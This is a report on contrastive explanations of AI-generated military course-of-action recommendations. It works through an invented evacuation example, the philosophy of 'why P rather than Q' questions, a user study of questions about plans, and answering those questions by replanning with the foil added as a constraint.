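# Contrastive explanations of military recommendations: why one course of action was preferred and what would reverse the choice

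## Courses of action, AI planners and the example used throughout

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this option rather than that one?". Military recommendations raise such questions because a staff normally prepares several plans, compares them and recommends one, so the recipient knows there were others. Computer programs can now draft the plans, score them or write up the result. When a program has made the comparison, anyone who wants to know why the other plan lost has to find out what in the program made the difference and what change to its inputs would have reversed the result.

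### How a staff arrives at a recommendation

A course of action is one of several candidate plans that a military staff prepares for a decision-maker to choose among. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's main planning manual, defines it as an option that would accomplish a mission, or contribute to it, and that can be developed into a detailed plan. A course of action specifies the forces, the area and the order of the main actions, and the staff works out the remaining details after the decision-maker has chosen.

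The planning group begins with tentative courses of action and tests each for viability. Each must be possible in the time and space available, with the resources the force is likely to have, and its likely gains must be worth the casualties and other losses. It must also accomplish the mission, follow the commander's guidance and cover who does what, when, where and why. Finally, it must differ enough from the other options for its comparative advantages and disadvantages to be clear, a test that NATO calls exclusivity and that is important for contrastive questions. The staff has to repair or drop any option that fails a test. The commander then reviews the remaining options, may add or remove some, and can revise the criteria for choosing.

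After that the staff analyses the options in detail and, if time permits, plays them out in a wargame, ideally against both the most likely and the most dangerous adversary actions. Under NATO guidance, the staff should treat the results as data points about risk and opportunity, not as validating or invalidating an option. The staff then compares the options, applying the same criteria with the same weights to each. The commander chooses the method of comparison, which can be free text, words such as "good" and "bad", a ranking or numerical scores. The staff recommends the option with the highest probability of success that fits the commander's attitude to risk and has acceptable costs. It presents the recommendation in a briefing, along with the assumptions behind the options. The commander may accept the recommendation, modify it, merge two options or send the staff back for a new one.

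Practice can fall short of this. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, draws on experience of teaching the US Army's planning procedure and describes staffs used to producing a single directed option along with "two throwaways". This is one instructor's observation, not a survey, but it is a good reason to ask about the alternatives. If the second option was included only to make up the number, asking "why not that one?" will probably reveal this, because nobody will have worked out a proper answer.

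The commander in this procedure helped set the criteria. A civilian leader, such as a defence minister who must approve an evacuation, may come in only at the end and see one recommended option with a short account of the others. The minister may know something that the staff does not, such as a neighbouring government's private promise to keep a road open. The minister may also fear a complete failure more than the commander does, and will have to answer for it in public. Asking "why not the other one?" is a quick way to find out whether any of this affects the choice. If a single weak point ruled out the alternative, the minister can ask the staff whether they can fix it.

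### An invented evacuation

Suppose a government must evacuate its citizens from a foreign city as fighting approaches. The staff has prepared three courses of action. An airlift scores 100 if the airfield stays usable and 0 if it does not, and the staff estimates the probability that it stays usable, *p*, at 0.8. A road convoy scores 90 if the road is open and 20 if it is blocked, and the probability that the road is open, *q*, is 0.7. Sealift is slow but scores 50 whatever happens. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not evidence about real airlifts or convoys.

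The staff compares a gamble with a certainty by calculating an expected score for each option. It multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results.

| Course of action | What it depends on | Score if that holds | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlift | Airfield stays usable (*p* = 0.8) | 100 | 0 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 |
| Road convoy | Road is open (*q* = 0.7) | 90 | 20 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 |
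| Sealift | Nothing uncertain | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rule is to recommend the option with the highest expected score, so the staff recommends the airlift. The convoy, which scores second best, is the runner-up.

An assumption is anything a recommendation takes as given, whether a fact, a probability, a rule or a value judgement. In this example, the two probabilities, the five scores and the rule are all assumptions. Each score combines everything the government cares about in an evacuation, including how many people get out and how safely, so it depends on someone's judgement about how to weigh those things. A minister who cannot accept a one-in-five chance of total failure might reject the rule, and therefore the airlift, while accepting every figure in the table.

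### Three kinds of system that could recommend the airlift

A staff officer could produce this table by hand. A program could produce the same recommendation in at least three quite different ways, each of which leaves something different for a person to inspect.

In AI research, a planner is a program that computes a plan from a planning model, which explicitly describes the starting situation, the goal, the possible actions and their costs. For the evacuation, the model might contain the fact that the citizens are in the city, the goal of having them at a safe base, and an action "fly out" that requires a usable airfield and changes where the passengers are. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal at a low total cost, with each action possible when its turn comes. The simplest planners treat every fact as either true or false, so the model has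 to include probabilities to handle *p* = 0.8. Researchers call such a planner symbolic because it represents facts and actions as separate symbols whose meanings people can look up. The planning model remains available afterwards, so a person can read it line by line, change it and run it again.

That is a real advantage, though it is easy to overrate. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) surveys explanation methods for systems that draw conclusions from explicit knowledge, including planners, and maintains that being symbolic hardly makes modern systems of this kind explainable by itself. It recounts that the first expert systems, programs that applied the rules of human specialists, could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, but this trace lacked information about the system's general goals and its strategy for solving the problem. A trace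 has another defect for the minister, because the steps that led to the airlift may contain nothing about the convoy.

Other systems search over simulated outcomes. They run each course of action through a simulator, usually many times with different chance events, and score how each run ends. In the evacuation, the airfield would stay usable in roughly 80 of every 100 runs, and the airlift's average score would settle near 80. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*, propose a design that relies on this method. Their program would run each friendly option against the most likely enemy one and compare the options on probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. They think the hand-written rules in present-day simulators make it hard to reflect the number of variables on a modern battlefield,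 so they would add AI models that learn from historical combat data, doctrine and the options judged best in tactical discussions.

After a simulation, the scores and settings remain available, as do the records of individual runs if someone kept them. A person can trace the airfield's 80 per cent to a particular line if the simulator uses hand-written rules, but there may be no such line if it has learned from data, and the figure would then come from many internal parameters. This matters more in a design like Park and colleagues' than in NATO's procedure. NATO treats a wargame as one of several sources of evidence, whereas in Park and colleagues' design the ranking comes largely from the simulation, so the simulator's assumptions pass more or less directly into the recommendation.

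The remaining kind is the language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Given a written description of the situation and the options, it can write "recommend the airlift" and add a paragraph of reasons. The record of this consists of the prompt, the answer and sometimes written reasoning. Anyone with access to the model itself can also examine its parameters, but they contain no entry for the airfield that a person could look up and correct.

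Actual designs may well combine these. Park and colleagues would use a language model to extract the unit's tasks from the higher headquarters' written order, and leave the scoring to the simulation. The convoy might then have lost because of how it performed in the simulation, or because the language model had earlier misread a sentence about the road. An explanation that covered only the simulation would miss the second possibility.

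### Describing, explaining and justifying

Suppose the minister asks "why not the convoy?" and is told that the convoy depends on the road and the airlift on the airfield, and that a blocked road still leaves the convoy with 20 points while an unusable airfield leaves the airlift with none. This answer is true, but it only describes how the options differ, and it would be just as true if the system had recommended the convoy.

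An explanation of why the system chose the airlift has to be about the system. In the simplest case, the explanation would be that the program recommends the option with the highest expected score, and that from *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7 it calculated 80 for the airlift and 69 for the alternative. Justifying the choice is a much larger task, because it requires showing that the choice was right. The minister needs reason to believe that the airfield's chances are about 0.8, that the scores reflect what matters in an evacuation, and that picking the highest expected score is a suitable way to choose when lives are at stake.

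An accurate explanation can accompany a bad choice, as it would if someone had typed 0.8 where the intelligence report gave 0.3. A good choice can also come with an explanation that is unrelated to how it was made. A badly written program that always recommends the first option on its list would recommend the airlift too, and a competent officer could then write an excellent case for the airlift that had nothing to do with why the program recommended it.

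The literature does not distinguish "justification" from "explanation", so readers have to do so themselves. Čyras and colleagues adopt an older usage in which "justification" means the rationale behind each step of a system's inference, which this report calls explanation. Park and colleagues want their system to give commanders "clear justifications" of how it derived each outcome, and they regard this transparency as essential for judging whether a course of action is optimal. Transparency may well be essential, but it cannot be enough, because a commander could follow the whole derivation and still not know whether the estimate of enemy strength it started from was reliable.

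Čyras and colleagues give an example from telephone network management. A planner proposes to reroute traffic through a certain data centre, and an engineer asks why. One possible answer is to present another plan that avoids the data centre and show that it does worse on some desirable measure. This describes a difference between the two plans, but it can easily be read as explaining or justifying the choice as well. It explains the choice only if the planner used that measure, and it justifies the choice only if that measure is the one the engineer ought to care about.

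### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful when it matches what determines the system's output. Suppose a system recommends the airlift "because the airfield will probably stay usable". If this explanation is faithful, the recommendation must depend on *p*, the probability that the airfield stays usable. Someone can test this by gradually lowering *p*, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the system switches to another option. If it still recommends the airlift when the airfield is certain to close, the stated reason did not determine the recommendation. A switch is good evidence for the explanation but does not show that it is complete, since factors the system left out may also have affected the choice.

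Faithfulness concerns only whether an explanation matches the system, so a faithful explanation can accompany worthless advice. If shelling closed the airfield last night and nobody has updated the planning model, "the model puts the airfield's chances at 0.8, and that is why it recommends the airlift" is still a faithful explanation. Persuasiveness is little evidence of faithfulness, because people tend to accept an explanation that offers the sort of reason they would give themselves, and an unfaithful explanation can do that too. A minister who is wrongly told that the recommendation depended on the airfield may send troops to protect it, when the recommendation really depended on something else.

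How thoroughly anyone can check an explanation's faithfulness depends on what they can inspect. With a symbolic planner, they can compare the explanation with the planning model and the search procedure, if they have both. With a simulation, they can compare it with the records and the simulator's rules, but this may be only a limited check if the simulator learned its behaviour from data. A language model produces its explanation in the same way as its recommendation, by continuing a text, so the only way to find out whether the explanation is faithful is to test it against what the model does.

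## What "rather than" adds to a why-question

Several philosophers who worked on explanation in the 1970s and 1980s concluded that "Why the airlift?" and "Why the airlift rather than the convoy?" are different questions, although the second looks like a fuller wording of the first. On their view, the words after "rather than" affect which answers are good, so a true answer to the first question may not answer the second. Those words name the foil, the alternative with which the asker compares what happened. An asker can also have a foil in mind without stating it.

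### Topic, contrast class and relevance

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) discusses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "apple" probably wants to know why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. Someone who stresses "eat" may want to know why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he chose the apple, since other fruit would have fed him just as well. An earlier theory treated a why-question as the word "why" attached to a single statement, so it could not distinguish these two questions. Van Fraassen credits this criticism to Alan Garfinkel and Jon Dorling and, before them, to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974.

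In van Fraassen's account, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the statement to be explained, the contrast class consists of the topic and its alternatives, and the relevance relation determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer. The asker assumes that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that some true and relevant answer exists. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the proper response is to correct the question.

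For the evacuation, the topic is that the system recommended the airlift. The contrast class might contain only the convoy, or also the sealift or telling the citizens to stay indoors. Naming the foil settles the contrast class but leaves the relevance relation open. Of two ministers who ask "why not the convoy?", one may want to know how the program reached its result, while the other may want reasons they could defend in parliament. The program's figures would satisfy only the first. "Rather than" therefore cannot express the difference between explaining a recommendation and justifying it.

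People also disagree about causes when they agree on the facts. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. He adds that these answers cannot simply go into one list, because the planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines the shrubbery gone, while the carriage-builder does the opposite. Similarly, with the airlift, an intelligence officer would hold the scoring rule fixed and correctly say that the airfield's 0.8 decided the choice. An adviser worried about a disaster would hold the 0.8 fixed and, also correctly, point to the rule, which lets a high average make up for a one-in-five chance of total failure.

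Garfinkel's best-known example is the bank robber Willie Sutton. As *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) recounts it, a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. Garfinkel concluded that people always explain a fact against a "definite space of alternatives", and that a different set of alternatives calls for a different explanation.

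A staff can make Sutton's mistake without meaning to dodge the question. Suppose the minister asks "why are we flying them out?" and means "rather than telling them to shelter where they are". The reply that the airlift scored 80 and the convoy 69 is true, but it explains only why the airlift was preferred to the convoy. The program could not have answered the minister's question, because none of its three options was to leave people where they were.

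An answer must also favour the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and van Fraassen admits that it is hard to say what favouring means. Hansson proposed that an answer is good if it makes the topic more probable than the alternatives are on average. But almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by this test the vitamin explains the recovery even if it has no effect on colds. The test would also allow "because the staff ran the program on a Tuesday" as an explanation of the airlift, since the program recommends the airlift on Tuesdays, as it does on every other day. A good answer has to mention something that made a difference, and many philosophers have turned to causes to capture this.

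### Lewis and Lipton on what made the difference

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner, the causes of each of these, and even the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could list it all, so every answer is partial, and people have various ways of indicating which part they want.

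Someone who adds "rather than" to a why-question is asking for information about the actual history that would not also have applied to the history of the alternative, if the alternative had happened. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped to bring him to Melbourne, but it doesn't answer the question because it would equally have helped to bring him to Oxford. In the evacuation example, his test rules out the fact that there are citizens in the city and the fact that the program picks the highest expected score, because both helped to produce the actual recommendation and would also have helped to produce a recommendation of the convoy.

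Lipton's *Making a Difference* found a gap in this test. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would then no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still pass the test, because an invitation to Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. The test therefore accepts causes that have an exact counterpart for the other option. "Because the airfield will probably stay usable" has this defect when given as the reason for not choosing the convoy, since the road will probably be open too.

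Lipton's proposal, which Miller quotes from a 1990 essay, is known as the Difference Condition. It requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to name a causal difference between P and not-Q, where P is the fact and Q is the foil. The answer has to cite something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart, or "corresponding event", in the history of not-Q, meaning what happened in the case where Q did not occur.

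His standard example is paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis sometimes causes many years after infection. Smith has paresis and Jones does not, and only Smith had syphilis. The syphilis caused Smith's paresis, and nothing corresponds to it in Jones's history, so it explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. It does so even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, because a cause can make the difference between two cases without making the outcome likely.

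Now suppose that Jones had syphilis as well. Smith's infection still passes Lewis's test, because it is a cause of Smith's paresis and could never have been a cause of paresis in Jones. It fails the Difference Condition, because Jones's history includes a corresponding infection. The condition seems to give the right result, since nobody would accept "because Smith had syphilis" after learning that Jones had it too. Van Fraassen has a similar case. A mother who asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis can be told about his syphilis. If someone asks why he, of all the members of his country club, has paresis, there is no answer, because the other members have all had untreated syphilis too.

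Lipton modelled his condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a scientist finds two cases that are alike except that the effect occurs in only one, then looks for whatever else differs. He acknowledges that his condition is too simple. He gives no general rule for what "corresponding" means, and he does not say what to do when the fact and the foil differ in several ways, some of which may work against each other.

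That last problem is normal when a staff compares plans. The airlift has a better chance of going well than the convoy (0.8 against 0.7) and a better score if it does (100 against 90), but a worse score if it does not (0 against 20). Either advantage would satisfy the Difference Condition, but neither was necessary for the result. If the airlift's chance of going well fell to 0.7, the same as the convoy's, it would score 70 and still beat the convoy's 69. If its best score fell to 90 instead, it would score 72. It would fall behind, at 63, only if it lost both advantages. A minister who was told "because the airfield is more likely to stay usable than the road" would have heard a true causal difference, but would be wrong to infer that the convoy would win if the two were equally likely to stay usable.

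### The case for contrastive answers

The argument that explanations should be contrastive is easier to test when its steps are stated separately. The version below takes its opening from Lewis and the rest mainly from work that Miller brings together.

1. Anything worth explaining has more causes than anyone could report.
2. Every explanation must therefore select some causes and omit others.
3. A good selection gives the asker the information that he or she lacks.
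4. The foil shows which information that is, because the asker is not puzzled by what the fact and the foil have in common.
5. A good explanation therefore cites what differs between the fact and the foil.

The opening premise is plainly true of car crashes but less obviously true of computer programs. In the invented evacuation, two probabilities, five scores and one rule determine the recommendation, and a minister could take them all in within a few minutes. A planning model with thousands of facts, or a simulation run a thousand times, is much more like the car crash. The case for contrastive answers is therefore stronger for large systems than small examples suggest.

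Premise 3 is reasonable as long as "the information that the asker lacks" includes corrections to the asker's false beliefs. Lewis lists failing to correct such a belief as one of several ways an act of explaining can go wrong. A minister who thinks the staff never considered the convoy needs to hear that it came second before hearing how it differed from the airlift.

Premise 4 is the weakest. People can show what they want to know without naming an alternative, as in Lewis's example of asking why, "in economic terms", the United States has no significant socialist party. A more serious problem is that an asker may need to know about something the fact and the foil share. Both the airlift and the convoy depend on the citizens being able to reach an assembly point. If they can't, both plans fail, but an answer limited to the differences between the plans would leave this out.

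Some why-questions have a good plain answer but no contrastive one. Lewis uses this distinction to deal with chance. A chance event has causes that people can report, but nothing in its history explains why it happened rather than the other possible outcome, because that outcome would have had exactly the same history. Simulations often produce such cases, at least if one treats the simulator's random draws as chance. If the airfield closes in one run, an analyst can describe the shelling that made a closure possible, but if asked why it closed rather than staying open, the analyst can only say that the draw came out that way. This doesn't affect questions about a recommendation based on the average of many runs, but it would if someone had run each option only once.

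So the argument supports the claim that an answer should address the asker's foil when there is one, but it does not show that all explanation is contrastive. Lipton gives a good practical reason for addressing the foil. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the causes will include many things the engine needs in order to run, and an owner who removed one of them might only stop the car. Asking why it is smoking *rather than running normally* directs attention to the fault. A minister who would prefer the convoy, and wonders whether the staff can do something about it, has a similar interest.

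### Whether "rather than" means more than "and not"

In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary why-question about the statement "P and not Q". Anyone who asks it assumes that P is true and Q is false, and on his analysis is asking why that is so.

Lipton argues that we can't explain why P rather than Q happened just by explaining P and pointing out that P ruled Q out. If we could, any explanation of P would work equally well for every foil that P excludes. A race at high altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, if Johnson is unusually good at altitude, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won, if Williams is just as good there. Similarly, the program in the evacuation example can recommend only one option, so the airlift excludes both the convoy and the sealift, but the airfield's chances of 0.8 explain the preference over the convoy much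 better than the preference over the sealift. If those chances had been 0.5, the program would have recommended the convoy. No change to them alone would have made it recommend the sealift, because the convoy would still have been ahead of the sealift by 69 to 50.

In Miller's account of the dispute, another objection is that a full explanation of "P and not Q" would be too long, because it would have to cover both P and not-Q. For a barn that burned down, this would mean listing everything that contributed to the fire, including the oxygen, and then saying why barns don't usually burn. Someone who asks why this barn burned rather than staying intact wants much less than that.

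A defender of Temple could accept all of this and still maintain that the question means "P and not Q", and that the foil only indicates which part of a very long answer the asker wants. This is close to Lewis's position, and it may be correct as a theory of meaning. It makes little practical difference for anyone answering the question, because the best answer changes with the foil on either view.

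P and Q could often both have happened, although "rather than" suggests otherwise, which gives Temple's reading some of its appeal. Smith and Jones might both have developed paresis, and in another of Lipton's examples a committee might have given its philosophy prize to both Jane and Frank. The asker assumes only that Q did not happen. This is easy to overlook with courses of action, because a system that must output one recommendation makes its options mutually exclusive, even though the plans themselves may be compatible. The government could fly out the sick and send everyone else by road, and under NATO's procedure a commander may merge two options. "Why not the convoy?" might then mean "why not the convoy as well?", and the scores of 80 and 69 would not answer that question, because nobody has scored the combination.

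### One choice and one history

The paresis example compares two histories that both took place, one in Smith's body and one in Jones's. But the system ran only once and recommended the airlift, so there is no actual run ending in the convoy in which to look for a missing cause. Lipton noticed this difficulty with a thermometer. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but there was only one thermometer, so the explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with another in which the temperature stayed the same.

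This difficulty is less serious for a program that scores every option, because it leaves calculations for both the convoy and the airlift that a person can compare. A planning program that stops at the first good enough plan may never have evaluated the convoy. Even when both calculations exist, they show how each score was produced, but the minister may want to know what would have reversed the ranking.

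Lipton replies that actual foils such as Jones are usually stand-ins. People would rather compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world, so they use someone similar. The underlying question is what would have been different beforehand if the effect had not occurred, and questions that go from effects back to causes tend to be hopelessly vague. If Johnson had not won the race, any number of earlier things might have been different. Naming a foil helps in two ways, which Lipton calls focussing and fixing. "Lost to Christie" is more definite than "did not win", and comparing Smith with Jones holds fixed everything their histories have in common.

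In the evacuation example, naming a foil removes only some of the vagueness. The system might not have recommended the airlift if it had used a more cautious rule and chosen the option with the best worst case. It would then have recommended the sealift, so this possibility drops out if the foil is the convoy. Other possibilities remain. If the airfield's chances had been 0.5, the airlift would have dropped to 50, and if the road's chances had been 0.9, the convoy would have risen to 83. The foil alone does not determine which of these to mention.

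In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation should allow people to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions by showing how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it cites. An intervention changes one thing from outside and lets the consequences follow. This reasoning runs in the other direction, forwards from a changed cause to its effects, so it avoids most of the vagueness, and the second history need not have happened.

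Woodward's approach suits computer programs particularly well. An analyst can replace 0.8 with 0.5 and run the program again, whereas nobody can go back and remove Smith's syphilis to see what happens. Rerunning the program comes very close to comparing a case with itself, which Lipton thought impossible to observe. The foil is still needed, because a program of any size allows endless what-ifs, most of which change nothing the minister cares about, and the foil identifies the ones that lead to the convoy.

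Miller defines these ideas formally using structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. For the evacuation, the variables would be the two probabilities, the five scores, the three expected scores and the recommendation. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already defined when the values of some variables are an actual cause of an outcome in such a model. Roughly, those values must have occurred, and changing them must be able to change the outcome, perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values.

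Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of values of the same variable. The first is the value the variable actually had, which was part of a cause of the fact. The second is a different value, which would be part of a cause of the foil in a hypothetical variation of the situation. An example is "The airfield's chances were 0.8 and not 0.5". This definition gives "corresponding", which Lipton left undefined, a meaning: the same variable with a different value. It also supplies the missing second history, which is the same model with something changed.

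The definition just given is for what Miller calls counterfactual questions, in which the foil never happened. He distinguishes them from bi-factual questions, which have the form "why P but Q?" and compare two things that did happen in different situations. Suppose the system recommended the convoy yesterday and the airlift today. Both runs happened, so an analyst can compare their inputs directly, as a doctor might compare Smith with Jones. If yesterday's estimate for the airfield was 0.5, the pair is 0.5 yesterday and 0.8 today. Any other inputs that changed overnight belong in the answer only if they helped to cause the results. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski had made a similar distinction, and Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber had sorted explanatory questions into four types, which apply to the evacuation as follows.

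| Question | What the answer compares | Miller's term |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system recommend the airlift? | Nothing, unless someone supplies a foil | None (a plain question) |
| Why the airlift rather than the convoy? | The actual run and an imagined run that recommends the convoy | Counterfactual |
| Why the airlift for this city but a convoy for that one? | Two actual runs for different places | Bi-factual |
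| Why the airlift today but the convoy yesterday? | Two actual runs at different times | Bi-factual |

People ask bi-factual questions when two cases that looked alike turned out differently. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* identifies the same motive in the comparison of Smith with Jones. Miller knew of no AI research on these questions, although he cites a study of intensive care doctors who wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Staff officers who watch a recommendation change as reports come in would find such comparisons just as useful, but the system would need to keep a record of its earlier inputs to provide them.

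He shows that his model is internally consistent and applies it to two standard AI problems, classification and planning, but he does not claim to have proved it correct. Using the model also requires a set of variables and equations. For a symbolic planner, these can come from the planning model. For a language model, an analyst would have to construct them, for instance by treating the prompt's description of the airfield as a variable.

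### What psychologists have found

None of this shows that people other than philosophers think in contrasts. Psychologists have studied the matter mostly by asking how people pick out one of an event's many causes. In 1986 Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people choose a condition that was necessary for the event and is also abnormal, meaning that it is missing from the ordinary cases they compare the event with. The philosopher Germund Hesslow, whose work Miller summarises, also uses the example of a barn fire. Oxygen, dry hay, the absence of sprinklers and a lit cigarette all contributed to the fire, but only the cigarette is missing from most barns that don't burn.

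Hilton and Slugoski used this idea to reinterpret earlier experiments on everyday explanation, treating each piece of information given to participants as a contrast case. Participants might learn whether other people behave the same way as a given person, whether that person behaves that way towards other things, and whether it has happened before. If hardly anyone else does what Ralph did, for example, the abnormal factor is Ralph, and people look for the cause in him.

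On this account, even a bare "why the airlift?" has a foil, which is whatever the asker regards as normal. A minister whose country has always evacuated its citizens by sea is likely to mean "rather than by sea", while an air force officer is not likely to mean that.

In 1990, Hilton developed the conversational side of this by treating an explanation as a reply to a question, subject to the principles that the philosopher Paul Grice had proposed for conversation. Speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more, and should keep to the point. An explainer who follows these principles omits what the listener already knows, and so must estimate what that is. Early expert systems violated both principles by printing a trace of every rule they had applied.

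Other experiments varied the comparison. In 1993 Ann McGill and Jill Klein distinguished between comparing an event with cases in which it did not happen and imagining the same case without a suspected cause. They linked the type of comparison people made to how the question was asked. Seth Chin-Parker and Alexandra Bradner reported in 2010 that changing the background against which people encountered something changed the style of explanation they gave for it. Miller's 2019 survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He later described the contrastive character of explanation as perhaps the survey's most important finding.

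This is decent evidence that people's explanations are sensitive to what they compare an event with, but weaker evidence about how they ask questions. The experimenters usually chose the events and the comparisons, and the events were mostly short stories about everyday life. Much of the surveyed literature is philosophical argument, so researchers have tested the claim less often than the number of papers suggests.

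### The questions people asked about plans

A study of people looking at actual plans comes closer to what is needed. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, recruited 15 people aged 21 to 39 with no background in planning through a website for research volunteers, and paid them £10 each. Each participant watched three animated plans, in which a family crossed a river under awkward rules about who could sail the boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants could write down any question about the first video, but for the other two they had to ask about actions or decisions in the plan. They rewatched each video until they had no more questions.

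They produced 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" and 5 were "how". The researchers then divided each "why" question into a fact and a foil, and sorted these questions by type of foil. The table below merges three small categories that all concern timing.

| What the participant asked about | Foil | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| An action in the plan | Leaving it out | 75 |
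| An action in the plan, compared with another | The other action | 35 |
| An action missing from the plan | Including it | 17 |
| The order of two actions | The reverse order | 10 |
| The time of an action | A different time | 14 |
| Anything else | None, or outside the study's scope | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues count every row except the last as contrastive, which makes 151 questions, or 89.9 per cent. They conclude that the vast majority of questions about plans are contrastive, and they build a planning method that answers such questions by finding a plan that contains the foil.

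The figure of 89.9 per cent deserves less weight than it appears to, because almost half of the contrastive questions, 75 of 151, asked why an action was in the plan, with its absence as the only alternative. Every why-question has such a foil. For example, "Why did the barn burn?" means the same as "Why did the barn burn rather than not burn?" Lipton thought this global foil too vague to help much, since an action can fail to happen in so many ways.

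The coding rules made a high figure almost inevitable. If a participant left the foil unspoken, the researchers supplied it, using the negation of the fact if they could find nothing more definite. They classed "what" and "how" questions as non-contrastive. They set aside six "why" questions, such as one about a square that changed colour in the animation, but regarded even these as contrastive. A "why" question could hardly have counted as non-contrastive under these rules, so the study could not have discovered that people ask such questions.

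The statistical test does not help either. The researchers report a highly significant result, but it shows only that people did not use "why", "what" and "how" equally often, which was already clear. The test also treats the 168 questions as independent, although only 15 people asked them, roughly 11 each. The instruction to ask about decisions probably did little to push participants towards "why", because 65 of the 67 questions about the first video, which came without that instruction, were "why" questions too.

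The smaller categories provide better evidence. In 35 questions, the participant had a particular replacement in mind. One asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and said the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Another 17 questions were about an action that the participant had expected but not seen. Together, these 52 questions, 31 per cent of the total, involved a specific alternative action. The participants had seen only one plan for each problem and no list of alternatives, so they must have thought of the other actions themselves.

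A minister or commander already has the staff's other options, so more of their questions would probably name a foil. The study provides no direct evidence of this, since its participants were watching puzzles and had nothing to decide. It does suggest that a system advising on evacuations should be ready for many questions like "why the airlift?" that name no foil. The runner-up is a natural guess at the foil the asker has in mind, but Sutton shows how such a guess can go wrong, and the system could easily ask.

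## Answering by working out the rejected plan

If a planner recommended the airlift without working out a convoy plan, anyone with the planning model can produce one by adding a condition, such as that the plan must use the road, and running the planner again.

The scores in the evacuation example are too coarse for this, because a planner works with actions and their consequences. Suppose the staff also has a planning model with travel times, again using invented figures. In the model, the airfield is usable, the road is open, and nightfall is ten hours away. The only platoon in the city is guarding a hospital. A convoy can take the direct road if the platoon escorts it, but must otherwise take a longer route.

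| Plan | Hours | Uses the road | Everyone out by nightfall | Platoon stays at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlift | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convoy with escort | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convoy without escort | 14 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sealift | 30 | No | No | Yes |

The planner looks for the plan that takes the fewest hours, so it returns the airlift.

### Planning again with the foil

Krarup and colleagues, whose volunteers supplied the 168 questions about plans, built a program that answers such questions in four steps:

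1. The user asks a contrastive question, such as "why fly them out rather than send them by road?"
2. The question becomes a constraint, here that the plan must contain the action "drive out". In their program, the user does this by choosing a form of question and filling in the actions.
3. The program writes the constraint into the planning model, which produces a hypothetical model.
4. The original planner solves the hypothetical model, and the program shows the new plan beside the old one with the differences highlighted.

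Adding a constraint to a planning model is called model restriction, because the constraint can remove plans but never add any. If Π is the original model and φ the constraint, every plan for the restricted model Π × φ is also a plan for Π. The program checks that each new plan is valid for Π before showing it.

The standard planning language has no way to require that a plan include a particular action, so step 3 has to express that requirement through facts and goals. Researchers call this kind of rewriting a compilation. For the road, the compilation needs one new fact, *has-driven*, which is false at the start.

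| | Original model | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| "Drive out" requires | Citizens in the city, road open | Citizens in the city, road open |
| "Drive out" makes true | Citizens at the base | Citizens at the base, *has-driven* |
| Goal | Citizens at the base | Citizens at the base, *has-driven* |

Only driving makes *has-driven* true, so any plan that reaches the new goal must include the drive. To forbid an action, the compilation adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action turn it false, and requires it to still be true at the end. Other compilations change the order of two actions or confine an action to a period of time.

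With the new goal, the planner returns the convoy with escort. The minister can see that going by road takes eight hours instead of four and that the platoon leaves the hospital. If a program has already scored every option, this method adds little, since restricting the choice to the convoy would return the 69 already in the staff's table. The method is more useful when the foil is only part of a plan. A minister who asks "why not send the sick by road?" has not said how everyone else should travel, and the planner can work that out.

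Krarup and colleagues illustrate the method with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, which must deliver two pallets. In the original plan, which takes about 20 minutes, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Tom's last action is to drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2, which looks pointless. When a user asks why Tom does this, the planner has to plan without that action, and it returns a 23.5-minute plan in which Tom delivers the second pallet. If Tom stayed at shelf 1 in the original plan, Jerry could not get there.

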